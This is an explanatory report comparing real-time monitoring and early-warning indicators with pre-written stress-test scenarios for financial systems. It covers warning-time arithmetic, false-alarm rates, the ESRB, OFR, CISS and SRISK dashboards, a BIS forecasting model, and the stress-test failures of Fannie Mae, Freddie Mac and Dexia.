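# Real-time monitoring and early-warning indicators as alternatives to scenarios drawn up in advance

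## Two ways to catch a system-wide failure, and how warning time is measured

Live monitoring means measuring a running system continuously or frequently to detect trouble as it develops. Grid engineers, stock exchanges and central banks all use some form of it. The main alternative is the scenario-based stress test, in which an authority describes adverse events in advance and checks how a firm or a whole system would fare under them.

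A typical stress test of banks starts with an imagined event, such as a war that pushes up interest rates. The authority translates the event into figures for bond yields, share prices and defaults. Each bank applies these figures to its own books and reports its losses. If its reserves would run out, the authority can make it hold more, which strengthens the bank while times are still calm. Live monitoring produces a signal but does not itself change the bank, so it is useful only if a person or a machine can act on the signal in the time left before the failure.

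### Why interaction failures are hard to list

Stress tests work best on dangers that somebody can describe beforehand. Emergent interaction failures are hard to describe in advance because they arise from how the parts of a system affect each other, even if each part works as designed. In *Managing global finance as a system*, a lecture he gave as chief economist of the Bank of England, Haldane (2014) recalled that regulators before the 2008 crisis believed a system of safe banks would be a safe system, which the crisis disproved. Links between banks spread small losses thinly enough that no bank fails, but they carry a large enough loss from bank to bank. In Haldane's simulation, a more tightly connected network switched more sharply from absorbing losses to spreading failures. Testing such a network only with moderate shocks would therefore make the links look protective.

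The number of combinations is also a problem. Fifty firms form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, even without counting the different ways each firm might behave. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which ones are harmful.

The parts of the system also change. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, conceded that advances in artificial intelligence had surprised the Bank that spring and that more surprises were likely. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added in November that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents (programs that take actions on their own), individually and in groups.

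### The case for watching the system

Haldane complained in 2014 that officials looked at world finance one country at a time. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) still built its surveillance around consultations with individual governments, under articles dating from 1944. Meanwhile, the average correlation between long-term government bond yields in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area had risen from about 0.1 in the decades before the mid-1980s to about 0.7. Similar assets in different countries moved together far more closely than different assets within one country, and a country-by-country review would miss that.

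Haldane proposed a global map of financial flows. Officials would follow it in close to real time from a "Star Trek chair" in front of a bank of monitors, much as meteorologists follow the weather. The IMF would maintain the map. Officials would also simulate shocks on it, so even this most ambitious proposal for monitoring included stress tests.

The lecture's evidence is more useful for describing a crisis than for predicting one. Its colour-coded charts of market correlations light up during crises, such as the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008. An early-warning indicator has to change before the failure, whereas a signal that appears during it mainly helps officials see where the damage is spreading.

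Battiston, Farmer, Haldane and colleagues (2016), in *Complexity theory and financial regulation*, gave a reason to expect earlier signals. They pointed out that ecosystems and the climate often lose resilience gradually, and unnoticed, before an abrupt change. A small disturbance can then bring down a system that would once have absorbed it. The loss of resilience shows up in ordinary fluctuations, which become larger and more lopsided. Each reading also resembles the previous one more closely, and separate parts of the network begin to move together.

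Their financial example comes from the Dutch interbank market, where Squartini and colleagues had counted the pairs of banks that were each other's debtor and creditor at the same time. The count means little until it is compared with the number expected by chance, which depends on how chance is modeled. A simple model keeps the total number of links between banks but places them at random, with every pair of banks equally likely to be linked. Compared with this model, the data show only a late, abrupt break in 2008. A more realistic model also keeps each bank's actual number of links, and the data then show a gradual drift from 2005, three years before the crisis.

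Three years' warning would be enough for almost any regulator. But Squartini and colleagues published in 2013, after the crisis, and their data gave an early signal with some benchmarks and none with others. An official in 2005 would have had to choose the right benchmark without knowing when the crisis would come. One crisis in one country also can't show how often the same drift appears without a crisis following.

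Battiston and colleagues raised a further difficulty. When an authority publishes a warning, banks and investors react to it, and the pattern that made the indicator useful may disappear, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. The comparison with meteorology fails here, because a forecast does not change a storm's course. They answered that the objection does not apply if only regulators see the indicator, or if the aim is to build barriers against contagion. Secrecy has a drawback, though, since they also found that public information about banks is too thin for a reliable estimate of systemic risk. They thought it would help a good deal if each bank merely disclosed how many other banks it deals with. Like Haldane, they wanted a dashboard on which officials could monitor the financial system and stress-test it in close to real time.

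### What a written scenario can find

There are two main arguments for drawing up scenarios in advance. The first is that a monitor shows only what it was built to measure. The second is that a reserve of cash or collateral must be in place before the warning comes, because raising it during a panic is slow and makes the panic worse. A large Bank of England exercise produced evidence for both arguments and some evidence against them.

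In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) asked around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses how they would respond to a sudden market shock. Each received a narrative covering ten business days, with paths for about 40 market variables. In the scenario, yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rose by 1.15 percentage points and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The firms reported what they would lose and what they would then do. The Bank added up the answers and compared them, which doesn't happen in an ordinary stress test, where each firm answers alone. It then ran another round under harsher conditions that reflected what it had learned.

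When the Bank compared the fund managers' answers with the banks', it found a misunderstanding about repo, a form of short-term borrowing against securities. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo to meet urgent needs for cash. The banks' answers implied that over a third of those managers would have got none from any participating bank for at least one of their funds. The banks had the money, but they were worried about their borrowers, and each was being prudent on its own account. It is hard to see how a data feed from a calm market could have shown this mismatch, because it was between what managers expected to borrow and what banks would refuse to lend in conditions that had not yet occurred.

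There was also trouble in the market for sterling corporate bonds. Many UK pension schemes invest through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowing to match the schemes' long-term obligations. After the shock, these funds asked the schemes for money to refill their buffers, and the schemes sold corporate bonds to raise it. The schemes and LDI funds alone wanted to sell about £4 billion of bonds, roughly as much as all the banks combined were willing to take on. Five banks accounted for 85% of that amount. The Bank warned of a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers can find buyers only at much lower prices. In *The SWES*, a speech on the results, Foulger (2024) concluded that behaviour that is rational for each participant can combine into a risk for all of them.

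The gilt market narrowly held up. After a crisis in 2022, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had recommended that LDI funds hold enough collateral to survive a rise in yields of around 2.5 percentage points, and in the exercise the funds met their first calls for collateral from that stock. This supports the argument for buffers, but the corporate bond result complicates it, because part of the selling there came from the rush to refill them.

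The findings soon became outdated because the exercise used balance sheets from 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market. A year later they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, together with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could now produce up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise. It knew about the change from money-market data it collects routinely, so monitoring picked up something the scenario no longer covered. The exercise also left out much of the detail of markets that trade at extremely high frequency, which makes it a poor guide to failures that take seconds.

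Scenarios on this scale are slow to produce. The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page dates the launch to June 2023 and the final report to November 2024, 17 months later. A second exercise, on private markets, began in December 2025 after 46 firms agreed to take part, and its final report is due in 2027, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) lists turmoil caused by AI as an option for the next exercise; one worry is that trading agents would all respond to a shock in the same way. The Bank will also include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

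### Lead time, response time and usable warning

The argument about buffers and the argument about signals meet in a simple subtraction. Lead time is the time between the first signal and the point at which nobody can stop the failure any longer. Response time is the time that people or machines need to notice the signal, decide what to do and carry it out. Usable warning is the difference:

usable warning = lead time − response time

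If the result is negative, the signal came too late to help, however accurate it was.

The Financial Policy Committee judges that a pension scheme should be able to deliver collateral to its LDI fund within five days. Suppose that a fund's buffer covers a rise in yields of 250 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), that yields rise by 25 points a day, and that an alarm sounds once they have risen by 50. The alarm sounds on day 2 and the buffer runs out on day 10, so the lead time is eight days. If the managers take one day to notice and decide, and the scheme takes the full five days to deliver, the response time is six days, which leaves two days of usable warning.

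Small changes to these invented figures reverse the outcome:

| Rise in yields per day | Buffer | Alarm | Buffer runs out | Lead time | Response time | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 250 points | day 2 | day 10 | 8 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 50 points | 250 points | day 1 | day 5 | 4 days | 6 days | −2 days |
| 25 points | 125 points | day 2 | day 5 | 3 days | 6 days | −3 days |
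| 50 points | 250 points | day 1 | day 5 | 4 days | 3 days | 1 day |

The alarm is the same in every row. Halving the buffer makes the alarm useless, because the buffer provides the lead time. In the last row, yields rise twice as fast, but the warning is usable again because the scheme delivers its collateral in two days.

Automation can shorten both response time and lead time. Trading halts and the protective equipment in power grids cut response time by removing the human decision. AI agents may cut lead time. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee is concerned such systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react, even if each system pursues its intended objective. The committee regards their present use in critical financial functions as limited. Michael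 Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has voiced the same concern about bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported that Breeden considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to keep a human in the loop for every action by an agent. If that is right, some responses will have to be automatic, with no person to question a bad signal before the system acts on it.

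### False alarms

A false alarm is a warning with no failure after it. Even a good indicator produces many false alarms when the failure it is meant to predict is rare.

Take an indicator that catches 90% of crises and sounds falsely in 5% of quiet months, in a market where a crisis comes once in 240 months, or 20 years. Over 4,800 months the numbers come out whole:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
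|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis months | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Quiet months | 239 | 4,541 | 4,780 |
| Total | 257 | 4,543 | 4,800 |

Of the 257 alarms, 18 (about 7%) precede a crisis. The other 93% are false because there are 239 quiet months for every crisis month, so even a low rate of false alarms in quiet months produces many of them.

The alarm raises the probability of a crisis from 0.4% to 7%, about seventeenfold, but a crisis remains unlikely. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even an indicator that caught every crisis would be right in fewer than 8% of its alarms. To be right half the time, an indicator could give false alarms in only 0.4% of quiet months, or roughly once in 22 years. Verifying that rate would take many decades of records. More frequent readings also produce more false alarms. At the same 5% rate, checking an indicator every trading day would produce about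 one false alarm a month.

At these rates, someone who stopped a market at every alarm would stop it unnecessarily about 12 times in 20 years and usefully at most once. Each stop does harm, including to firms that must sell something that day to meet a call for cash. A grid operator who disconnects customers on such a signal causes a blackout to prevent one that is unlikely to happen. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile only if the harm it would avert is more than about 14 times the harm the action causes (1 ÷ 0.07), assuming the action works.

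One remedy is to wait for confirmation from a second indicator. If that indicator is equally reliable and fully independent of the first, its warning raises the probability of a crisis to about 58%. However, indicators of the same market are seldom independent, and waiting a month shortens the lead time by a month.

The other remedy is to match the response to the probability of a crisis. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that when the Bank spotted a concern, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. A 7% chance of a crisis easily justifies a conversation of that kind. A power grid can collapse within seconds, which leaves no time to talk, so engineers have to set the threshold for automatic disconnection in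 advance and accept the false alarms it causes.

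## Systemic risk dashboards and how often they are updated

Financial authorities have built part of what Haldane asked for. Public bodies and universities now run several systemic risk dashboards, which are regularly published sets of indicators of strain across a financial system. How much warning a dashboard can give depends partly on how old its data are when they appear, and on whether its indicators measure a danger still building or a disruption already begun.

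### What the dashboards contain

The broadest dashboard comes from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the European Union's financial system as a whole. It is a long set of charts under eight headings: links between institutions, the wider economy, credit, funding and liquidity, market prices, profitability and solvency, the structure of the financial sector, and central counterparties (clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers and absorb losses if a member defaults). The ESRB does not combine the charts into one score. The June 2026 issue, ESRB (2026), carries a disclaimer that the dashboard is "not an early-warning system" and that nobody should draw mechanical conclusions from it.

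The ESRB publishes its risk dashboard every quarter. *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) reports that the ESRB produced one issue on 12 June, held its General Board meeting on 25 June and released the charts to the public on 2 July. Even the newest figures were almost three weeks old by then. The quarter-end figures for clearing houses dated from 31 March at the latest, so they were at least three months old. The ESRB's *Interactive risk dashboard* is "updated live", but this does not make the quarterly statistics more recent.

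In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crisis, directs the Office of Financial Research (OFR) to monitor risks to financial stability. OFR (2017) announced two separate tools for this and compared them to measuring blood pressure and body temperature. The Financial Stress Index, which corresponds to the temperature reading, combines 33 market variables such as yield spreads, share valuations and measures of volatility. Their weights come from dynamic principal component analysis, a statistical technique that estimates how the variables move together. The index is zero when stress is normal and positive when stress is above average. The OFR calculates it after each US trading day, using data that are two business days old.

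The other tool was a heat map of 58 possible weaknesses in the financial system, such as high household debt or heavy borrowing by financial firms. It coloured each indicator from green to red according to where it stood in its own long-term range. The OFR updated the map quarterly and discontinued it after the last quarter of 2019, according to its *Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor* page. The agency still monitors hedge funds, money market funds, short-term funding and the largest banks, but no longer has a single heat map of the whole system.

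An index also needs upkeep. *Transition to Alternative Reference Rates in OFR Financial Stress Index* (2023) reported that seven of the stress index's original 33 variables relied on LIBOR or other benchmark interest rates that were being phased out, so the OFR had to find substitutes.

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS), a number between 0 and 1 shown in the first chart of the European Systemic Risk Board's dashboard. It has 15 inputs for the euro area. The ECB's *Composite indicator of systemic stress (CISS)* page describes two versions. The bank updates the older one every Monday with the previous week's figures and the newer one daily with the previous day's.

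New York University's V-Lab, a research centre at the Stern School of Business, ranks financial firms by a measure called SRISK. It updates the ranking weekly using only public data, so the share prices are recent, but the debt figures are only as recent as each firm's last published accounts.

| Tool | Inputs | How often it appears | Age of the data on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB risk dashboard | Charts under eight headings | Quarterly | Almost three weeks at best; three months or more for quarter-end figures |
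| CISS, newer version | 15 market measures | Daily | One day |
| CISS, older version | 15 market measures | Weekly | Previous week |
| OFR Financial Stress Index | 33 market variables | Every US trading day | Two business days |
| OFR vulnerabilities monitor | 58 indicators | Quarterly, until the end of 2019 | Not stated |
| SRISK | Share prices and debt of major financial firms | Weekly | Up to a week for prices; often months for debt |

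### How the Composite Indicator weights widespread stress

The CISS is designed to rise much further when several markets are in trouble together than when one market alone is in deep trouble. Chavleishvili and Kremer (2021) set out the daily version in *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth*. Its inputs cover the shares of financial firms, the shares of other companies, money markets, bonds and foreign exchange. Most measure how sharply prices swing or how much extra interest lenders demand for taking a risk.

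The calculation first turns each input into a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of readings so far that were no higher than today's. If today's gap between corporate and government bond yields is at least as wide as 90% of readings to date, it scores 0.9. Scoring by rank makes inputs in different units comparable and limits the effect of a single outlier.

The next step is to estimate how closely each pair of scores moves together. The correlation is high when both scores are well above the midpoint of 0.5, or both well below it. Today's reading has a weight of 15%, and the weight shrinks slightly with each earlier day, so the latest five trading days carry more than half of the total. This lets the correlations jump when a crisis starts.

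Finally, the calculation multiplies the two scores in each pair by each other and by their correlation, and averages the results. It also pairs each input with itself, at a correlation of 1:

CISS = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ × zⱼ × ρᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of inputs, zᵢ is the score of input i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j. The method comes from portfolio theory, in which a portfolio is riskier if its investments tend to fall together.

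An invented example with three inputs shows the effect. Suppose that one market scores 0.9 and the other two score 0.3, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. The inputs paired with themselves contribute 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99. The products of different inputs are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09. Each occurs twice in the sum, which makes 1.26, and multiplying by the correlation leaves 0.25. The total of 1.24, divided by nine, gives an index of 0.14. The other rows follow in the same way:

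| Scores of the three markets | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

Between the second row and the last, the average score less than doubles, from 0.5 to 0.9, while the index rises more than fivefold. In the first row, the index is low even though the markets move closely together, because they are all calm. Correlation matters even more in the real index, where 210 of the 225 products involve two different inputs.

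Chavleishvili and Kremer call an index of this kind "coincident", meaning that it measures stress as it occurs. If a central bank calms the markets, the reading falls, even if the weakness that made the rescue necessary is still there. According to the Review of Finance's *CISS of death*, a summary of the published version of this research, stress was high in every US recession in the sample, but it was sometimes high without one.

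### SRISK for a single bank

The CISS covers whole markets, so it cannot identify a weak bank. SRISK estimates how much capital an individual firm would lack in a crisis, which V-Lab defines by default as a 40% fall in the stock market over six months.

V-Lab assumes that a firm should hold capital worth at least a fraction k of its assets. The fraction is 8% in most of the world and 5.5% in Europe, where accounting standards differ. The long-run marginal expected shortfall (LRMES) is the fraction of their value that the firm's shares are expected to lose in a crisis. For US firms, V-Lab uses daily returns to estimate how volatile the firm's shares and the market are and how closely they move together. It then simulates the next six months many times and averages the shares' losses over the runs in which the market falls by 40%.

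After the crisis, the firm's assets equal its debt plus whatever its shares are still worth. It needs k times that sum and has only the remaining value of the shares. The difference simplifies to:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − LRMES)

Equity here is the market value of the shares before the crisis. Suppose a US bank has debt of $900 billion, shares worth $100 billion and an LRMES of 60%. Its SRISK is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.4 = 72 − 36.8, or $35.2 billion. After the crisis, its shares would be worth $40 billion and its assets $940 billion. It would need capital equal to 8% of those assets, or $75.2 billion, which is $35.2 billion more than it would have.

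A bank's rank depends on its share of the financial sector's total shortfall. V-Lab describes SRISK as a "market-implied stress test", in contrast to the official tests, which are annual and use confidential data. The description is fair, because SRISK contains one very simple scenario written in advance. The weekly update changes the prices and debts that go into the scenario, but not the assumed 40% market fall.

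### Slow build-up and present stress

The OFR built two tools because a financial system can be fragile and calm at the same time. Its stress index measures disruption on the day, whereas its heat map covered conditions that could cause or amplify a disruption later. The ECB made a similar division in 2018, when its *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term* presented an indicator that tracks slowly accumulating risk early enough for preventive policy. It complements another index with a much shorter lead time.

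The credit-to-GDP gap is the build-up indicator in the ESRB's dashboard. It divides the total credit to a country's households and non-financial companies by the country's annual output, and measures how far this ratio is above or below its long-term trend. A large positive gap means borrowing has grown unusually fast relative to the economy, which may point to a credit bubble. ESRB (2024) specifies a trend that uses only data up to the quarter being measured and changes very slowly, so that a few years of rapid lending show up as a gap.

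In its guide to the indicators, ESRB (2026) calls the gap an early-warning signal and describes its forward-looking performance as strong across a large sample of banking sectors. The guide gives no counts of hits and false alarms to support this, and a strong average can hide poor results in individual countries. It says the gap is still distorted in the Czech Republic and Slovakia because banks there removed bad loans from their books after a crisis in the late 1990s. Credit can also rise for years without a bubble in a country whose financial sector is young and growing.

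A recession produces another kind of false signal. If credit is 150 and annual output is 100, the ratio is 150%. If output then falls by 5% and nobody borrows more, the ratio rises to 158%. The gap widens even though lending has stopped growing, and an official who mistook this for a boom might tell banks to hold more capital during a slump. The ESRB therefore advises particular care in downturns.

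Indicators of vulnerability and stress gave very different readings before the 2008 crisis. When the OFR applied its tools to that period, many vulnerability indicators were orange or red, including those for house prices, household borrowing and borrowing by financial firms, but the stress index was very low. By the time stress was high, lenders were already pulling their money out of Lehman Brothers and similar firms.

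On this evidence, the first signal came years before the failure, long enough to raise capital requirements or restrict mortgage lending. But no official could have acted on it, since neither the OFR nor its heat map existed yet. The agency also chose the map's categories to reflect risks that had contributed to past instability, so we should expect them to fit 2008. A fairer test is what the map showed before anyone knew the outcome. In October 2017 it was red or orange for key asset valuations, some consumer and business debt, and US government borrowing. The next severe stress in markets came in 2020 and began with a pandemic. High valuations and debt may have made that shock worse, but an official who expected a crisis soon after the 2017 signals would have waited more than two years.

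### The volatility paradox

Market-based measures can look calmest while risk is building up, which economists call the volatility paradox. The calm helps to produce the risk by letting firms hold more securities under the same loss limits. Suppose a trading firm limits its loss on a bad day to $10 million. If a bad day means a price fall of 2%, the firm can hold $500 million of securities. After a long quiet period, a bad day means a fall of only 1%, and the same limit lets the firm hold $1 billion. If falls of 2% then return, the firm loses $20 million in a day and must sell about half its holdings to get back within its limit. Other firms with similar rules have to sell at the same time, and their sales push prices down further.

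Chavleishvili and Kremer found that volatility and the extra interest investors demanded for risk were persistently low in almost every market segment before the 2008 crisis. The low CISS in those years was therefore an accurate measure of stress, but it was not evidence that the system was safe. The ESRB's dashboard also includes an estimate of the probability that two or more large banks will default within a year. This estimate has the same weakness because it is derived from the price of insurance against default, which reflects how worried investors are.

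SRISK depends on share prices, so a boom can mask growing debt. Suppose that the invented bank borrows another $100 billion while its shares rise by half, and later the shares collapse. LRMES stays at 60% throughout:

| | Debt | Value of shares | SRISK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $900 billion | $100 billion | $35.2 billion |
| During the boom | $1,000 billion | $150 billion | $24.8 billion |
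| After the collapse | $1,000 billion | $50 billion | $61.6 billion |

During the boom the bank has more debt, yet its measured shortfall is 30% smaller. As the share price collapses, the shortfall more than doubles, although the bank has not borrowed any more. By then new capital is expensive because investors have just marked down the shares.

*The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, by the economist Jon Danielsson, criticized the CISS as "Too low before a crisis. Too high after a crisis." The index peaked in December 2008, three months after Lehman failed. Danielsson objected in particular to using it to set the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. In Danielsson's view, authorities that followed the index would let capital fall when it should be rising.

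The criticism applies to anyone who treats a low CISS as a reason to be less vigilant. It is weaker against using the index to decide when to release an existing buffer, because buffers are meant to be released during acute stress, which the CISS measures. Danielsson's example of a misleadingly low reading, 0.05 in August 2017, is also weak because the next severe stress came long afterwards. Regulators could use a build-up indicator to guide how they accumulate the buffer and a stress index to guide how they release it.

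### Forecasting stress with a neural network and a language model

Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, have tried to forecast stress about three months ahead. They used a neural network to make the forecast and combined it with a large language model that searches the news for an explanation.

The forecast concerns a small price gap in the currency market. If a euro costs 1.10 dollars and a dollar costs 145 yen, a euro should cost 159.5 yen. If it sells for 160 yen, a trader can buy euros through the dollar and sell them directly for yen, earning half a yen on each. (Real gaps are much smaller.) Traders normally close such a gap within seconds, so when gaps persist, something is preventing them from trading freely. The researchers treat the euro–yen gap as an early sign of wider trouble. They measure it every minute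 and use its variation over each day as their indicator.

The network uses more than 100 daily financial variables, including bond yields, currency spreads and stock market volatility. It predicts the indicator's average over a 20-day window that begins 60 business days later. It assigns each variable a changing weight that supervisors can inspect. The researchers trained it on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on the following three and a half years.

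The model signalled elevated risk before the banking turmoil of March 2023. Two BIS economists wrote in a January 2026 article for the Systemic Risk Centre that there were also signs before the UK pension fund crisis of September 2022. None of the model's variables related directly to banks, where the trouble of March 2023 started, so a supervisor would have known that something was wrong but not where to look. The model did not forecast the market disruption at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, even though its training data ran past that episode. The researchers attribute this to the shock coming from outside the financial system.

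The comparison with simpler methods is limited. The benchmark was an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values and in this case did little more than carry the current level forward. Aquilina and colleagues report that statistical tests favour the network as a real forecast, but they do not quantify its advantage in their policy brief. They also argue that its forecasts of trouble are more likely to come true because its predictions fluctuate less than the benchmark's. But smoothness does not make a forecast reliable, since one that never changed would be useless. Only a count of how many alarms were followed by stress, and how many were not, could show whether the network's alarms are more reliable, and the test period contains just a handful of episodes.

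According to the Systemic Risk Centre article, a separate BIS study by Aldasoro and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast conditions in US markets. For the worst tenth of outcomes in the currency market three months ahead, the error was up to 27% lower than that of autoregressive models. The error measure penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which suits a supervisor whose main worry is underestimating a crisis. The 27% is a best case, and it does not measure how often the model would have raised a false alarm.

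The language model's contribution is harder to judge. In July 2023 the network predicted stress and gave high weights to certain currency variables. The researchers later gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro financial news from that month and asked it to find causes related to those variables. Its shortlist included disagreement about US interest rate policy, which did contribute to turmoil in the market for US government bonds that October. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its training data probably included accounts of the October turmoil, even though the researchers gave it only news from July. A convincing test would use forecasts and explanations that the researchers record before the outcome is known.

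If the method works, three months would give supervisors enough time to question firms and prepare emergency lending, but not to run a system-wide exercise like the Bank of England's, which took 17 months.

### What a daily reading can do about a failure that takes minutes

Suppose a market collapses at 2:30 p.m. and nobody can stop the damage after 2:50 p.m. The lead time is at most 20 minutes. The first CISS reading that includes the collapse appears the next day, and the first OFR reading two business days later. Both readings arrive too late for officials to stop the damage, however quickly they look at them.

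A daily index may not register such an event even afterwards. The CISS calculates volatility from the change in price between one day and the next, so if prices plunge and recover within the same afternoon, the index may hardly move. Finer data help to record these events. The indicators that Aldasoro and colleagues built include how long dealers take to quote a price for US government bonds, and they show brief "flash" disruptions in 2014 and 2021. Because these indicators are also daily figures, they help in studying such a disruption but not in stopping it.

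Dashboards are more useful for preparing a system for a fast failure. The damage from a sudden fall in prices depends on things that change slowly, such as how much hedge funds have borrowed and how much cash banks hold. In June 2026 the ESRB's General Board warned that forced sales by heavily indebted investors could amplify a fall in asset prices. A quarterly figure for those debts is recent enough for setting borrowing limits or collateral requirements in advance.

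The other main use is to direct attention. The OFR starts an investigation with its indicators, then continues with market intelligence and expert analysis. In a crisis that lasts weeks, a daily stress index can also help a central bank judge whether its emergency measures are working. Chavleishvili and Kremer's daily version was used to monitor conditions in this way during the pandemic.

Officials who use a dashboard still need other sources of information. At its June meeting, the ESRB's board judged that risks from the economy and markets had eased but that cyber risk had become severe, citing the capabilities of the newest AI models. The dashboard that the ESRB released after the meeting has no indicator of cyber risk under any of its eight headings. The most recent review of the dashboard's composition that the ESRB mentions was in late 2019.

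## Bank and fund failures that stress tests missed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee much of the American mortgage market, comfortably met the capital standard from their official stress test a few months before the government took them over in 2008. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. Episodes like these support live monitoring only if current data showed the danger earlier and somebody could have acted on the data. In several cases officials had the data but acted too late or not at all.

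### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against defaults. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a supervisor for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to build a stress test to determine how much capital they needed. The work took almost a decade. When the test came into force in 2002, three prominent economists concluded in a paper for Fannie Mae that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" for a company that met the standard.

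Every quarter, OFHEO took the mortgages then on the companies' books and projected ten years of defaults, early repayments and losses. The projections assumed that interest rates would either rise or fall sharply and that house prices would follow the path they had taken in one southern region of the United States from 1984 to 1993, rising 2% over the first ten quarters and then falling 11% from their peak. Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force.

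*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen) reconstructs the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. OFHEO, their regulator, had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, though borrowers' behaviour changed. A loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60% in the older data, and 16 times as likely by the end of 2008. At the end of 2007, the old model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, and around 2% did.

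The researchers then re-estimated the model each quarter using only the previous seven years of loans. In a third version they added borrowers' credit scores, the paperwork behind each loan, local unemployment and county house prices. They ran all three versions through OFHEO's own scenario and compared the projected losses with the legal minimum capital for guarantees, 0.45% of the loans:

| Version of the model | Losses first appear | Losses exceed the 0.45% minimum | Projected loss at the takeover |
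|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Early 2008 | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | First quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | End of 2006 | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.7% |

The government took control on 6 September 2008, so re-estimation alone would have moved the warning from the quarter of the failure to about eight months before it. Every row used the same mild scenario, so the improvement came from fresh data. The result supports monitoring in that respect, but the data were useful only because a stress test turned them into a capital requirement.

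Frame and colleagues also replaced OFHEO's house prices with the actual fall of almost 18%. The version with added variables then exceeded the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. This longer warning is less convincing, because nobody in 2006 knew how prices would move.

Even the improved versions of the test showed the companies as healthy until the housing market turned, because OFHEO assumed that they would take on no new business. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test of an earlier year's books could not include them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO to keep the assumption because they considered any forecast of future loans speculative. Quarterly monitoring would pick up new loans only after the companies had taken on the risk.

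OFHEO had legal and political reasons not to change its stress-test model. It read the law as requiring a test that anyone could reproduce, so it published every equation and parameter, and any material change would have been cumbersome. It also depended on Congress for its budget, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO would have faced the same pressure if it had used an early-warning indicator.

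Eight months would probably not have been enough. The companies would have had to sell a lot of new stock, charge more for guarantees or shrink. Frame and colleagues point out that the resulting reduction in mortgage lending might have made the crisis worse. The US Treasury eventually supplied the companies with $187.5 billion.

### Dexia and the weight given to safe assets

The European Banking Authority published its 2011 stress test results on 15 July. Eight of the 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia finished the adverse scenario with core capital of 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. In early October, as lenders withdrew, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing, and Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion.

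Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, much of which it had to renew continually. The published test measured capital over two years and did not examine whether a bank could keep borrowing from week to week. The pass mark was also a problem, because regulators multiply each asset by a risk weight, which may be zero for a eurozone government bond, and compare capital with the total. Suppose a bank has assets of €500 billion and capital of €15 billion. Its capital is only 3% of assets, but if the average risk weight is 30%, its risk-weighted assets are €150 billion and its official ratio is a respectable 10%.

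Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared official tests with SRISK, V-Lab's estimate of a bank's capital shortfall in a market crash. The two methods projected similar losses, and both predicted banks' later losses reasonably well. The results diverged when regulators translated losses into required capital. The official requirement was low and proved inadequate, and the researchers attributed the difference to risk weights.

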